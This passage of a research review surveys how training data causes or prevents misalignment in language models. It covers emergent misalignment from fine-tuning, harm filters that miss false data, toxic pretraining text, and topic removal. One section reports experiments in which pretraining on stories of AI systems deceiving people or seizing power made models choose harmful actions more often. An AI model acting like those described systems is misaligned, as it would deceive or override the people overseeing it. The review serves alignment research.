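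None of this work tests a large set of mistakes that people made in good faith. The nearest results come from Vetter and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on human-written web pages about villains and domination. This did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a model wrote from the same pages did, with up to 10.8% of answers misaligned. The web pages may be safer because people wrote them or because they don't look like a chatbot's replies. Either way, the result makes it doubtful that scattered errors on web pages cause much of this misbehavior.

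### Why wrong advice spreads to other subjects

Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters in pretraining, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice would then strengthen a malicious character, because imitating it makes such advice more probable, and the model would imitate it in other conversations too. They found an internal feature that responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better.

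Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute this account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They found that a model's answers were more malicious the closer a question was to the training data in the original model's internal representation. The rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73. This fits the misalignment that appeared mainly in contexts resembling the training data. If they are right, the danger from a bad example depends heavily on how much it resembles the questions users will ask.

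### Filters that look for harm

The usual safety filters would miss most harmless-looking errors. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues ran two filters on their datasets of false accounts of events. Llama Guard, a classifier for harmful text, flagged at most 2.2% of any dataset, and a GPT-4o judge flagged at most 1.2%. Both flagged 76% to 99% of openly harmful medical and financial advice. A fact-checker would catch more of the false accounts, but it would pass true updates that contradict what the model has learned. The researchers argue that a model can't distinguish such an update from a falsehood, although they trained models only on false accounts.

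In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), filtering by predicted harm often reduced the misalignment that came from fine-tuning on UltraChat, a real dataset of chatbot conversations, though in one test its advantage was within the margin of error.

Two other results suggest that checking examples one at a time can fail. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that removing the harmful actions from synthetic records of AI agents at work did not make the records safe to train on. According to *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), responses that are appropriate in their original context can lead a model to misbehave in other contexts. A truth filter would miss this problem too, since every response might be correct.

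### Toxic text in pretraining

Researchers who filter pretraining data have mostly removed unpleasant or dangerous text, and that text may be entirely true. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that heavily filtering out toxic text, such as insults and hate speech, produced models that wrote the least toxic text but were also the worst at recognizing toxicity.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how toxic pretraining data affects models after later training. They pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from the forum 4chan, up to 25% of the total. The table gives toxicity scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, from one of their two tests.

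| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan posts | 10% 4chan posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions | 39.27 | 37.62 |
| Training to prefer better responses | 38.86 | 27.45 |
| Weak steering of internal activations | 36.30 | 16.25 |

Training on toxic posts made the model more toxic when it was left untreated, but less toxic when it was treated. The researchers think that a model trained on more toxic text represents toxicity more separately from other concepts, so a treatment can suppress it without disturbing much else. With steering, the benefit was largest when toxic posts made up around 10% of the training data, and shrank beyond that. Stronger steering lowered toxicity further but made the models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

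This research did not test whether some falsehoods in pretraining would likewise make a model easier to correct. Toxicity is a poor stand-in for falsehood because an insult is usually recognizable from its wording, while pages that assert the myth about cracking knuckles use much the same words as pages that refute it.

### Removing a whole topic

The same difference explains why filtering out a topic is much easier than filtering out errors. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to produce models that lacked knowledge related to biological weapons. They removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, then pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. This took out 8.42% of the pretraining documents, many of them presumably harmless. In a gentler version, a classifier checked the flagged documents from the last stage of training,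 which nearly halved the share removed from that stage. The filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

Filtering left the models with little knowledge of the topic but did not lower their scores on unrelated tests. The models also resisted relearning the topic through as many as 300 million tokens of further training on related text, far longer than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after pretraining. But a filtered model could still use the missing information when the prompt supplied it, so filtering had not taught it to refuse. Filtering could also lead to confabulation, since a model that has never read about a subject may guess when asked about it.

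### Text about how AI systems behave

Web text includes many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model learns to act like the AI systems described in its training data. They pretrained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. One was trained on ordinary data, and another on the same data without most of its text about AI, which had made up around 9% of the total. The other two were trained on the ordinary data plus synthetic documents equal to about 1% of it. One model's documents showed AI systems behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well. The researchers then described situations to each model and had it choose between a good and a bad action. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

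| Pretraining data | Situations covered by the synthetic documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing text. A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the ordinary model may have had little preference either way until the good examples gave it one. With thousands of documents per situation, the first column partly measures how well the model learned what those documents taught. That can't fully explain the result for other situations.

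The advantage remained after later training. When a prompt told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model pretrained with good examples. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one, much as the toxic posts made later correction easier. However, good examples in pretraining did not protect a model from emergent misalignment when the researchers later fine-tuned it on bad data.

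These large improvements in behavior had almost no effect on the models' factual knowledge. On PopQA, a set of questions about little-known subjects, the ordinary model answered 11% correctly, the filtered one 10%, and those with good examples 10% or 11%.

*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) argues that a model pretrained only on safe text can still combine harmless pieces into harmful behavior. Its method keeps the text and inserts a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" after each passage. Verdicts of "true" or "false" might help in a similar way, but someone would first have to work out which passages are true.

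Commercial safety filtering targets material other than wrong training examples. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam's developers removed duplicates, sexual content and personal data from the model's pretraining text.
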